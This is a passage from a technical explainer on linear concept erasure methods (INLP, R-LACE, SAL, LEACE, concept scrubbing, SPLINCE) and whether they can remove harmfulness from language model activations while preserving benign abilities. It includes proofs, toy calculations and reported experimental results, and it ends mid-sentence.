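# Linear concept erasure in language models: removing harmful concepts, preserving benign abilities, and where linearity fails

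## What it means to erase a harmful concept from a model's activations

Linear concept erasure methods edit a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output, so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen property from them. Researchers developed these methods for fairness and interpretability. For example, they would remove gender from a text model's representations of biographies so that a classifier predicting professions could not use it, or remove a grammatical property to find out how much the model depended on it. In safety work, the property is harmfulness, and researchers hope to remove a harmful concept without changing anything else, so that the language model is hard to trick into dangerous answers but still as good as before at mathematics or code.

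Both "lost" and "harmful concept" need pinning down, because the literature uses each in more than one sense.

### Activations, labels and probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network adds something to the list. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update for token t at layer l as

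h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + Attention(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term is the output of a small feed-forward network. The list h is the *activation*, which we call X from here on. It is a point in a space with one dimension per entry in the list. Because attention mixes in earlier tokens, the activation at the last token of a request can carry information about the whole request.

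Nothing in that list is marked "harmful", so the experimenter has to supply the concept as labels. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) defines a concept as a column of values, one per example, that records whether the property is present or how strongly. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, take harmful instructions from public collections such as AdvBench and Sorry-Bench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The target concept Z is then 1 for the harmful instructions and 0 for the harmless ones. In practice, "harmfulness" means whatever separates the two sets. If the harmful prompts happened to be shorter, an eraser fitted on these labels would treat length as part of the concept.

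A *probe* is a classifier trained to predict the label from the activation. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, w·x + b, while a nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network. Pont and Garth score a concept by how much the best probe lowers the prediction loss compared with the best constant guess, which ignores the activation. A score of zero means the best probe does no better than that guess.

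A high probe score is easier to overinterpret. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that succeeds only because the activations encode which word is present, and the word mostly determines the category. The model also may not use all the information its activations contain. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method, recommends intervening on the model to find out which properties it uses, since a probe measures only what someone can extract. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge researchers to consider what they can conclude from the mere presence of information.

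### Directions and subspaces

The simplest way for a model to represent a concept is as a direction in activation space. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the classic example, in which the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen", so the shared difference serves as a gender direction. Zhao and colleagues get a harmfulness direction in much the same way, by subtracting the mean activation of harmless instructions from the mean activation of harmful ones. A single activation can have components along thousands of directions at once. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the activation for the Matterhorn would score high on "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak".

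Some concepts need more than one direction. Models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and likewise the months, and a circle takes up a plane, so each of these concepts occupies a two-dimensional *subspace*.

The *linear representation hypothesis* generalises from such cases. It proposes that language models encode human-interpretable concepts as directions or low-dimensional subspaces of activation space, and that an activation's position along them gives the concept's strength. Evidence that this holds for one concept in one model does not show that it holds for harmfulness in another.

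In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the linear representation hypothesis is several hypotheses under one name. One concerns constant offsets, like the gender example, and another concerns whether a linear probe can read the concept. Changing the coordinates of the activation space by an invertible matrix A turns an offset v into Av, but it turns a probe's weights w into the inverse transpose of A times w. Although v and w have the same number of entries, the direction from which a probe best reads a concept may not be the direction along which the concept moves the activation. Deleting only the direction that one probe found can therefore leave the concept readable by a newly trained probe.

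### Two standards of removal

*Linear guardedness* means that no linear predictor of Z does better than a constant guess under any convex loss. A loss is the penalty that training minimises, and the convex ones include cross-entropy and squared error, which most probes use. *LEACE* (2023), the paper by Belrose and colleagues that introduced the best-known affine eraser, proves that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation. An edit therefore meets this standard if harmful and harmless requests have the same mean activation afterwards.

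*Full independence* is a much stronger condition. It requires the mutual information between the edited activation and the label Z to be zero, so that no predictor of any kind can recover Z from the activation.

Four clusters of points in a plane show how far apart the two standards are. Put harmful requests at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), benign requests at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers in each. Both classes have their mean at (0, 0), so the data are linearly guarded, and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy settles on a coin flip. Yet the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every harmful request and −1 for every benign one. The concept is fully present, and one multiplication reads it off. (The words "convex loss" in the definition matter here. A straight cut that isolates one harmful cluster would label three of the four clusters correctly, but no convex loss rewards a linear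 probe for finding it.)

Many operations in a language model could do that multiplication, or approximate it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses a similar picture to show that even a four-way softmax classifier, one of the mildest nonlinearities in use, can recover the label completely from linearly guarded data, because it predicts the quadrant and the quadrant determines the label. *LEACE* limits its argument that a guarded model cannot use the concept to cases where the family of probes is expressive enough relative to the model, which is an obvious concern for linear probes on a deep network.

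Full independence is also hard to verify, because one nonlinear probe's failure to recover the concept doesn't show that every other probe would fail. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) blocked particular nonlinear predictors but found that the protection did not carry over to other nonlinear predictors.

### Three things called a harmful concept

When a user asks a model for help making a dangerous pathogen, at least three different things inside the model could be called the harmful concept.

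- **Recognition.** The activations carry information that this request is harmful. Labels on prompts, harmful against harmless, define it.
- **Hazardous knowledge.** The model can produce the facts and procedures that the request calls for. The usual measure is WMDP, a multiple-choice test that, by the count in *ICCU* (2026), has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.
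- **Disposition to harmful output.** The model tends to produce abusive or dangerous text, whether or not any specialist knowledge is involved. RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, is a common test.

Treating hazardous knowledge and toxic language as the same kind of target makes removal measurably less effective. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) studied unlearning, which retrains a model's weights, whereas erasure edits its activations. On four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, an objective designed for hazardous knowledge cut toxic output by only 2–3%, while one aimed at toxicity directions in several layers cut it by 6–24%. These results come from small models and a single research group, but the gap is wide enough to make "harmful concept" a poor label for both targets.

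Even within one kind of harmful concept, the same topic can have both harmful and benign uses. *ConceptGuard* (2026) collects 2,583 pairs of such uses across 68 concepts and reports that four current unlearning methods separate them poorly. An eraser fitted to distinguish chemical-weapon questions from cooking questions may well learn to detect chemistry in general instead of its harmful use.

Recognition is the odd one out, because safety training depends on it. A model refuses a harmful request and answers a harmless one, and to do that its computation has to tell them apart. Suppose an edit makes the activations at some layer fully independent of whether the request is harmful. Everything the model does afterwards depends only on those activations and on random sampling, so by the data-processing inequality (processing cannot create information that its input lacks) the output is independent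 of harmfulness too:

P(refuse | harmful) = P(refuse | harmless)

Before any edit, the three chat models that Zhao and colleagues tested refused between 96% and 100% of the harmful instructions in AdvBench. If a model's recognition of harmful requests were perfectly erased, it would refuse harmful and harmless requests at the same rate, whether that rate was 98% or close to zero. It would therefore lose the ability to refuse selectively, which it learned in safety training.

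The argument requires all the activations that later layers receive, taken together, to be fully independent of the concept. Editing only the last token is not enough, because attention can copy the information back from earlier tokens. Linear guardedness is not enough either, because a later layer may still compute the equivalent of the product in the four-cluster example, and the model may refuse on that basis. A linear eraser might therefore leave refusal working because the concept remains in nonlinear form. The argument also applies only to recognition. A model stripped of hazardous knowledge can still recognize a request for it and refuse.

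### Testing removal and preservation

Three kinds of evidence help show whether a concept has been removed. A linear probe trained on the edited activations should predict the concept no better than a constant guess. If the aim is to make the activations fully independent of the concept, a nonlinear probe should fail too. The model's behaviour should also change in a way that fits the concept, such as lower accuracy on WMDP, less toxic text, or fewer harmful answers under jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training).

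Erasure must be tested with probes trained after the edit. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) examines a soft filter that shrinks activations along chosen directions without deleting any. Because the shrinking is reversible, a new linear probe can compensate by adjusting its weights. Across three models and seven target concepts, the average balanced accuracy of new probes was 0.893 both before and after filtering. A probe trained before the edit could have failed on the filtered activations, making the concept seem erased. The paper also tested true linear erasers, which did reduce what new probes could detect, but it generated no text after erasure, so it does not show how the models would have behaved.

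Erasing a concept so that a probe can no longer detect it can leave a model's behaviour unchanged if the model never used that information. Behaviour can also change while the concept remains. Atil and colleagues cite earlier work on a model trained to be less toxic by preference optimisation, which adjusts a model towards responses that people prefer. The internal vectors that promote toxic text largely survived, and small changes elsewhere steered the activations around them. The model would therefore score well on a toxicity benchmark despite doing badly on a test of whether the concept had been erased.

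Avitan and Goldberg (2026) point out in *MANCE* that activations encode many concepts that correlate with the target, and that removing the target puts these concepts at risk. Preservation therefore needs its own tests. The most direct is a *benign probe*, trained to predict some label Y that ought to survive. Pont and Garth use it to compute an interference score, defined as 1 minus the ratio of Y's probe score after the edit to its score before. The interference score is 0 if the edit left Y as readable as before and 1 if it wiped Y out. The second test is language-model loss, which measures how well the edited model still predicts ordinary text. The third is a task benchmark such as MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

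Benign-label recovery, language-model loss and MMLU scores can't substitute for one another. A benign label can remain fully recoverable from the edited activations even when the later layers, which were never trained on such activations, produce worse text from them. Language-model loss is an average over all the text, so serious damage to one narrow skill may barely change it. MMLU scores would fall if the model's abilities collapsed generally, but could easily stay the same if the model started refusing questions about household bleach.

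An evaluation also has to score removal and preservation together, because replacing every activation with the same constant passes every probe test for removal, and a method that changes nothing passes every test for preservation. Atil and colleagues multiply a removal score by MMLU accuracy above chance, so a model that forgets everything scores zero. By this measure, their own method for removing hazardous knowledge scored 0.00 on Llama 3.1 8B, while the unmodified model scored 0.29.

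### The claim under examination

*Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls an intervention "faithful" if the edited activations no longer encode harmful concepts and the model keeps its benign capabilities. The paper claims that this is feasible in linear settings but not in the general nonlinear setting. The version accepted at ICML 2026, retitled *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, keeps this claim in its abstract and proposes training models so that harmful concepts become more linear.

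Yang and colleagues claim that erasure is feasible for linear concepts and infeasible for nonlinear ones, but they use a different standard of removal for each. For linear concepts, they adopt the condition from *LEACE* that the edit must bring the covariance between activations and labels to zero. They describe the result as independence, with "linearly guards" in brackets as if the two were the same, but *LEACE* proves only linear guardedness. For nonlinear concepts, their impossibility theorem requires full independence. Because both the geometry of the concept and the standard of removal change between the two cases, it is not obvious which change makes erasure infeasible.

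It is also unclear which harmful concept they mean. Their formal setup treats harmfulness as a class label on the input, which is closest to the model's recognition of harm. But their proposed training requires that recognition, because the model has to name the unsafe concept in a request and then refuse.

Given activations X, a target concept Z and a benign label Y, the question is whether an edit r exists such that r(X) hides Z, from linear predictors or from all predictors, while Y stays as readable and the model as capable as before. The answer may depend on how Z relates to the content worth keeping, rather than on linearity. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves its guarantees for nonlinear erasure on the assumption that this content is statistically independent of the concept. Where the two are entangled, part of the benign content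 reveals the concept, so no edit can keep all of that content and hide the concept completely.

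## How linear erasure works

Every linear erasure method starts from a set of activations, each labeled for the target concept. From these it computes a matrix P, and sometimes an offset b, so that the edit r(x) = Px + b hides the concept. The edit can then be applied to any new activation, labeled or not. The methods differ in which directions P removes and how much benign information it removes along with them.

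A toy dataset with two coordinates, x1 and x2, illustrates the differences. Half the activations come from harmful requests, with mean (0.5, 0), and half from harmless requests, with mean (−0.5, 0). Over the whole dataset, each coordinate has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Only the mean of x1 differs between the classes, but x2 is strongly correlated with x1.

### Deleting one probe after another: INLP

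Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, finds a probe that can read the concept, deletes what the probe uses, and looks for another. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, set it out as a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations. For a yes/no concept, the classifier has a single weight vector w.
2. Project every activation onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of points where its weighted sum is zero. For a single w, this replaces x with x − w(w·x)/(w·w).
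3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and repeat.

The loop ends when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class, although researchers often fix the number of rounds in advance. For a yes/no concept, each round deletes one dimension, perpendicular to those already deleted.

The main test used GloVe, which assigns each word one fixed vector. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 7,500 most male-associated words, the 7,500 most female-associated words and 7,500 neutral words, and ran 35 rounds of erasure. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3% after the edit, but a small neural network still scored 85.0%.

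The toy data show why INLP can need 35 rounds to remove one concept. A least-squares probe on those data has weights proportional to (1, −0.8). It uses x2 because subtracting 0.8·x2 cancels much of the variation in x1 that is unrelated to harmfulness. INLP deletes the direction (1, −0.8), but the class means differ along (1, 0), so the distance between them only falls from 1 to about 0.62. The second round finds the remaining gap and deletes the only dimension left, which removes the concept along with all other information in the data.

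Ravfogel and colleagues also point out that guardedness is a property of a whole dataset. A probe trained on biographies from all professions can fail to recover gender while one trained only on nurses' biographies still succeeds. They therefore train each round's classifier on examples from one randomly chosen profession. Similarly, in safety work, an eraser fitted on requests of every kind might leave harmfulness detectable by a probe trained only on chemistry questions.

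### Playing a game against the probe: R-LACE

INLP always deletes the direction that the current probe likes best. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead look for the deletion that would hurt the best possible probe the most. Their method, R-LACE, fits a probe θ and a projection P against each other:

min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(z, θ·Px)

The sum runs over the labelled examples. The probe is trained to minimize the loss, while the projection P is chosen to maximize it. P must be an orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions. The user sets k, and the recommended value is the smallest one that drives the loss to its maximum.

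With squared error, the exact solution to the game is to delete the direction of the covariance between activations and labels. INLP's first step instead deletes the direction of the regression weights, which is generally different. In the toy data, the weights point along (1, −0.8) and the covariance along (1, 0). Ravfogel and colleagues could therefore prove that, for squared error, INLP may delete more dimensions than it needs to.

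Classification has no such formula, so R-LACE searches by gradient steps. This search is difficult over orthogonal projections, which keep or delete each direction completely and so have only 0 and 1 as eigenvalues. R-LACE instead allows any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. It alternates between improving the probe and improving the matrix for a set number of loops, then rounds the result to an orthogonal projection. This method is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

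Linear erasure worked well on BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018. The data were short online biographies labelled with gender and profession. A linear probe on BERT's activations predicted gender with 99.32% accuracy. After R-LACE deleted a single direction, gender accuracy fell to 52.48%, about what always guessing the same gender would score, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.14% to 78.86%. Deleting one direction with INLP left gender accuracy at 98.98%. Deleting 100 lowered it to 53.21%, but also lowered profession accuracy to 71.94%. Most of that loss in profession accuracy was unnecessary, since R-LACE reduced gender accuracy to a similar level by deleting one well-chosen direction.

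### Subtracting the difference in means: mean projection and SAL

That one direction can be computed without a search. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) use *mean projection*, which takes the difference between the mean activations of two classes and projects it out. A concept with n classes needs only n − 1 such projections. On the toy data, mean projection removes the direction (1, 0) and leaves (0, x2).

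On the GloVe gender task, mean projection needed one deletion, while INLP needed 10 to 15. Haghighatkhah and colleagues attribute part of the difference to INLP's classifier, a support vector machine. Its boundary depends on the points at the edges of the two classes, so it may not reflect where most of the points lie.

On SimLex-999, which compares the similarity of word vectors with human judgements of word similarity, the vectors scored 0.489 after INLP and only 0.373 after mean projection. INLP's improvement came from deleting arbitrary directions and had nothing to do with gender, since the score rose in the same way when the researchers followed mean projection with some random projections. This is a problem for anyone who uses INLP to learn what a concept does in a model, because some of the effect comes from the extra deletions.

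*Spectral attribute removal* (SAL) achieves a similar result using the cross-covariance matrix Cov(X, Z), whose entries record how each activation coordinate varies with each label. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) applies a singular value decomposition to this matrix, which ranks directions in activation space by how strongly they covary with the labels. SAL deletes the top k directions, where k is the smallest number for which the largest singular value exceeds the (k+1)th by a chosen factor. *Full-rank* SAL deletes every direction with a nonzero singular value.

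On GloVe, deleting one direction had no effect on gender accuracy, and deleting two reduced it to 50.2%. That is odd, because two classes have only one difference in means. The activations probably weren't centred. The method assumes that they average to zero, and if they don't, the top direction can mostly reflect their overall mean, and the gender direction comes second.

### Why equal means are enough

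INLP and R-LACE check their work by training probes. The equal-means theorem in *LEACE* makes that unnecessary. In full, it says that three statements are equivalent:

- The activations are linearly guarded.
- Every class has the same mean activation.
- Cov(X, Z) = 0.

In the proof, Z has one entry per class, equal to 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. The share of examples in class i is p_i, that class's mean activation is μ_i, and the overall mean is μ. Every class has at least one example.

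**Equal means imply guardedness.** Suppose every μ_i equals μ, and take any linear predictor c + Bx. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. So within class i,

E[loss(c + BX, i) | Z = i] ≥ loss(c + Bμ_i, i) = loss(c + Bμ, i)

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs c + Bμ for every activation. Averaging over the classes shows that every linear predictor's loss is at least as high as that of some constant predictor.

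**Guardedness implies equal means.** If no linear predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss, then none does under cross-entropy. The best constant guess under cross-entropy gives class i its true frequency p_i, and it corresponds to B = 0. Since no other B does better, the slope of the loss with respect to B must be zero at that point. The slope for the row of B that belongs to class i is

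E[(p_i − Z_i)X] = p_i·μ − p_i·μ_i = p_i(μ − μ_i)

Every p_i is positive, so this can only be zero if μ_i = μ.

**Equal means are the same thing as zero covariance.** By the definition of covariance,

Cov(X, Z_i) = E[X·Z_i] − E[X]·p_i = p_i(μ_i − μ)

which is zero exactly when μ_i = μ. It is also the slope from the previous step with its sign reversed. A probe that starts from a constant guess first moves along the covariance, and when the covariance is zero it has nowhere to go.

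For an affine eraser r(x) = Px + b, the offset b drops out of the covariance, which leaves

Cov(PX + b, Z) = P·Cov(X, Z)

The edited activations are therefore linearly guarded if and only if P·Cov(X, Z) = 0, which means the kernel of P must contain every column of the cross-covariance matrix. For k classes, those columns span at most k − 1 dimensions, because the columns, p_i(μ_i − μ), sum to zero. If linear guardedness is the only goal, a yes/no concept such as harmfulness needs at most one deleted direction, however complicated the concept is.

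Mean projection and full-rank SAL both satisfy the condition, so both guarantee linear guardedness, although the papers that introduced them did not prove this. INLP satisfies it only once the directions it has deleted happen to include every difference between class means.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues seem to contradict this by constructing datasets where mean projection fails. In these datasets, a few extreme points pull a class mean away from most of its class, so a linear classifier can still separate most of the two classes after the projection. But they measure failure by the number of misclassified points, and that number is not a convex loss. Their other method, Tukey median projection, replaces the mean with a kind of multidimensional median and has a guarantee on misclassifications, but it is impractical to compute exactly in high dimensions.

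The theorem also concerns the full distribution of activations, but in practice an eraser is fitted to a sample. It can make the means in that sample exactly equal, but the means of new activations will differ slightly, and they may differ a lot if the new requests are of a different kind. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* allows for this by splitting the 200 examples in each setting into 120 for fitting the eraser, 40 for the new probe and 40 for the final test. A second analysis holds out whole pairs of instructions.

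### The smallest edit that works: LEACE

The condition P·Cov(X, Z) = 0 determines which directions P must remove, but not what P does to the others. Setting P to zero satisfies the condition but destroys all the information in X. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine eraser r that satisfies the condition while minimizing the distortion E‖r(X) − X‖².

Earlier methods used orthogonal projections, which send each point to the nearest point in the target subspace. This is optimal for a fixed subspace, but the erasure condition constrains only the kernel of P, so we can choose a different subspace that may be closer to the data.

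Whitening makes the best choice easy to find. Let W be the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of X. The whitened activation U = W(X − E[X]) has uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1. We then rotate U so that its first m coordinates span the columns of W·Cov(X, Z). Only these m coordinates covary with the labels.

Each centred coordinate of the original activation is a weighted sum of the whitened ones, Σ c_j·U_j, and its edited version is another weighted sum, Σ a_j·U_j. Because the U_j are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared difference between the two is simply

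Σ (a_j − c_j)²

Erasure forces the first m weights a_j to zero. The others are unrestricted, so the smallest edit leaves them unchanged, with a_j = c_j. Because this argument applies to each coordinate separately, the same edit is also the smallest under any weighted squared distance.

Translated back into the original coordinates, the result is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X])

Here Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of W·Cov(X, Z), and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Read from right to left, the formula centres the activation, whitens it, picks out the part that covaries with the concept, unwhitens that part and subtracts it. The fit needs only means and covariances, which a program can accumulate in one pass through the data. It does not require iteration or a stopping rule.

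For a yes/no concept the formula simplifies. Let v be the difference between the two class means, and let w = Cov(X, X)⁻¹v, which points the same way as the weights of a least-squares probe. Then

r(x) = x − v·[w·(x − E[X])]/(w·v)

LEACE moves each activation along v by an amount measured with w, so it uses both directions that Yao and colleagues distinguish. When v and w are parallel, LEACE orthogonally projects out the mean difference. Direction ablation, the usual edit in work on refusal, is this special case up to an offset.

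In the toy data, with harmful examples labeled 1 and harmless examples labeled 0, Cov(X, Z) = (0.25, 0).

- **Whiten.** W = (√5/3)·[[2, −1], [−1, 2]]. It turns (0.25, 0) into a multiple of (2, −1).
- **Project.** The projection onto (2, −1) is Q = (1/5)·[[4, −2], [−2, 1]].
- **Unwhiten.** W⁺ = (1/√5)·[[2, 1], [1, 2]], and multiplying out gives W⁺QW = [[1, −0.8], [0, 0]].

Subtracting this from x gives

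r(x) = (x1 − (x1 − 0.8·x2), x2) = (0.8·x2, x2)

LEACE replaces x1, the coordinate that reveals the concept, with 0.8·x2, the best linear estimate of x1 from x2, which doesn't reveal the concept. The distortion is E[(x1 − 0.8·x2)²] = 1 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 0.36. Orthogonal projection returns (0, x2), with a distortion of E[x1²] = 1. INLP eventually deletes both coordinates, with a distortion of 2.

INLP's first round and LEACE both move the toy data onto the line through the origin and (0.8, 1). INLP moves each point by the shortest route, along (1, −0.8), and the class means stay apart. LEACE moves each point along (1, 0), and the class means meet at the origin.

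LEACE and full-rank SAL preserve the same information when they edit the same activations, because their kernels are identical. For example, both (0.8·x2, x2) and (0, x2) contain only x2, so a new probe can recover exactly the same information from either. LEACE's lower distortion means that the edited activation is closer to the original, which matters a great deal in a language model because the later layers are not retrained after the edit. However, LEACE never uses the benign label Y, and low overall distortion does not guarantee that a particular Y survives.

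LEACE's projection is oblique, so unlike an orthogonal projection, it can make an activation longer. In the toy data, it sends (0, 1) to (0.8, 1), which is 28% longer. In early experiments with many layers, some activations grew until the computation broke down. *LEACE* fixes this by checking whether the edit raises the total variance and, if so, blending LEACE's matrix with SAL's until the variance returns to its original level. Any such blend still satisfies P·Cov(X, Z) = 0, so the guarantee still holds.

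Oracle LEACE makes an even smaller edit, but it requires the true label of every activation. It shifts each class so that its mean equals the overall mean and changes nothing else, which gives a distortion of 0.25 on the toy data. It suits laboratory experiments better than deployment, where requests don't come labeled as harmful or benign.

### Erasing at every layer: concept scrubbing

A language model has dozens of layers, and an edit to one of them leaves the others free to bring the concept back. *Concept scrubbing* applies LEACE to all of them in turn:

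1. Compute the activations that enter the first layer, for every example in a labelled dataset.
2. Fit LEACE on these activations and store the resulting P and b.
3. Apply the edit.
4. Run the layer on the edited activations to get the input to the next layer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last layer.

Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model and switching them on together may fail to erase the concept, though it would be simpler. An edit at layer 1 changes the activations that reach layer 2, and with them the class means. An eraser fitted on the old activations deletes the old difference in means but leaves part of the new one. A layer can also turn a nonlinear trace of the concept into a linear one, as multiplying the coordinates would in the four-cluster example, and an eraser fitted on the unedited model would not be fitted to delete this new linear trace.

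Fitting in sequence takes a lot of storage or time. Belrose and colleagues stored every example's activations between layers, which took up to 500 GB. Recomputing the activations from the start for each layer avoids this storage, but the computation time grows with the square of the number of layers.

They argue that INLP could never work for this, because it removes so much at each layer that the scrubbed model would produce gibberish.

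### What the 2023 experiments found

*LEACE* repeated the biographies test. The method reduced the gender probe's accuracy to chance by deleting one direction, and it ran about 100 times faster than R-LACE. A profession classifier scored 79.3% on the original activations and 77.3% on the edited ones.

The researchers also measured that classifier's bias by its true-positive-rate gap. For each profession, this is the difference between the shares of women and men whom the classifier identifies correctly, and the reported figure is the root mean square over professions. This figure fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the edited activations, accuracy recovered slightly, to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the improvement.

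The LEACE result is consistent with the theorem. Linear guardedness gives men and women the same average score for each profession over the whole dataset, but it doesn't equalise their scores among nurses or among surgeons. Picking the profession with the highest score is also a nonlinear step, which the theorem doesn't cover. For safety work, the worry is that an edit may work well while the rest of the model is frozen but much less well after someone fine-tunes the later layers.

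The next experiment erased part of speech, a concept with 18 classes such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT at a time. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while INLP deleted 360 over 20 rounds and a probe could still predict part of speech better than chance. LEACE hurt word prediction most at layer 11 and INLP hurt it most at layer 6, so the two methods lead to different conclusions about where BERT relies on part of speech. The INLP result is hard to attribute to part of speech because INLP deleted hundreds of dimensions.

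The last experiment was scrubbing, in which the researchers removed part-of-speech information from every layer of Meta's LLaMA models and of Pythia, a family of open research models. They fit the erasers on about 4 million tokens and tested them on another 4 million. They measured loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. As a control, they deleted random subspaces of the same dimension.

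| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
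| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The last column is the loss of a predictor that knows how common each token is and ignores the context completely.

Belrose and colleagues take the results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. Erasing it raises the loss partly because a model that can't tell nouns from verbs is worse at predicting the next word. The loss also rises because the directions that separate nouns from verbs carry other information, and because the edit gives later layers activations unlike any in training.

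Comparing SAL with LEACE shows how much damage an erasure method can do beyond removing the concept. Both methods make part of speech linearly unreadable at every layer, so removing it should raise the model's loss by about the same amount with either method. Yet on LLaMA 7B, SAL's loss is 1.51 bits higher than LEACE's. Most of that difference is presumably damage, which a researcher who had tried only SAL would have attributed to the removal of part of speech.

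Nobody knows how much of the increase under LEACE, from 0.69 to 1.73, is also damage. LEACE minimises distortion one layer at a time, which doesn't necessarily minimise harm to the model's predictions. The random control doesn't show how much is damage either, because seventeen random directions in a space of thousands hold very little of the activations' variance, whereas the directions that separate parts of speech may hold a lot. *LEACE* describes its edits as surgical, but that is hard to accept when scrubbing left three of the four Pythia models worse than the predictor that ignores context.

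Part of speech is an extreme case, because every word has one and almost every prediction depends on it. Harmfulness is much narrower, so scrubbing it might do far less damage, but these experiments can't show whether it does. Belrose and colleagues asked for tests on much narrower concepts that measure whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

Later work has erased narrower concepts. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) scrubbed syntactic structure, and in some tests only one construction, a prepositional phrase attached to an indirect object. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT, one layer at a time. Its random control was fairer because it matched the real edit's energy as well as its dimension. The edit passed 8 of 11 checks that it affected only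 the intended concept, so some collateral damage is likely even with narrower concepts and a single edited layer.

The same experiments measured how far apart BERT places two minimally different sentences. Erasing negation at layer 11 shrank the distance between a sentence and its negation by about 10%, compared with 0.1% for the control. Most of the distance remained even though the edit had made the class means equal.

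## When a linear edit can separate harmful from benign concepts

LEACE does not use the benign label Y, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular benign ability survives the edit. On the toy data from the last section, LEACE turns (x1, x2) into (0.8·x2, x2) whatever Y is. If a benign label's covariance with the activations is (0.16, 0.2), the edit leaves it unchanged. If the covariance is (0.1, 0), the edit reduces it to zero, and no linear probe can read Y from the edited activations. Distortion sums squared changes over all directions, so it can barely increase even when the edit removes an ability that depends on a low-variance direction.

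Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, called existing removal methods "overzealous" because they also delete part of the features worth keeping. The obvious remedy is to specify which features the method should preserve.

### Erasing one label and protecting another

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add Y to the problem. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an earlier version), looks for a projection P that meets two conditions at once:

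P·Cov(X, Z) = 0

P·Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y)

The first condition is the one for linear guardedness. The second requires the edit to leave the covariance between the activations and the benign label unchanged.

Their first theorem states that such a projection exists if the column spaces of the two whitened cross-covariance matrices share no direction, and it gives the projection with the least distortion. When both labels are yes/no, each column space is a single line, so the two conditions conflict only if the harmful and benign covariances lie along the same line.

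The formula works in the same whitened coordinates as LEACE.

1. Centre and whiten the activation to get u.
2. Find the harmful subspace A, which the columns of W·Cov(X, Z) span, and the benign subspace B, which the columns of W·Cov(X, Y) span.
3. Split u into a part in A, a part in B and a part perpendicular to both. Because A and B share no direction, there is only one way to do this.
4. Drop the part in A and keep the other two.
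5. Undo the whitening and add the mean back.

For yes/no labels, let a and b be vectors of length 1 along the harmful and benign directions, at an angle θ to each other. The edit in whitened coordinates is then

M(u) = u − a·(n·u)/sin²θ, where n = a − cos θ·b

The vector n is perpendicular to b, so n·b = 0 and the edit doesn't change b. Since n·a = 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ, the edit subtracts exactly a from a, leaving zero. LEACE's version is u − a·(a·u), which also removes a, but takes away b's component along a whenever the two aren't perpendicular.

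As in LEACE, this is the smallest possible edit because the two conditions determine what happens to every vector in A and B, and changing any vector perpendicular to both would only add distortion.

Take the toy data again, with a benign label whose covariance with the activations is (0.1, 0.2). LEACE changes this covariance to (0.16, 0.2), and mean projection changes it to (0, 0.2). SPLINCE gives

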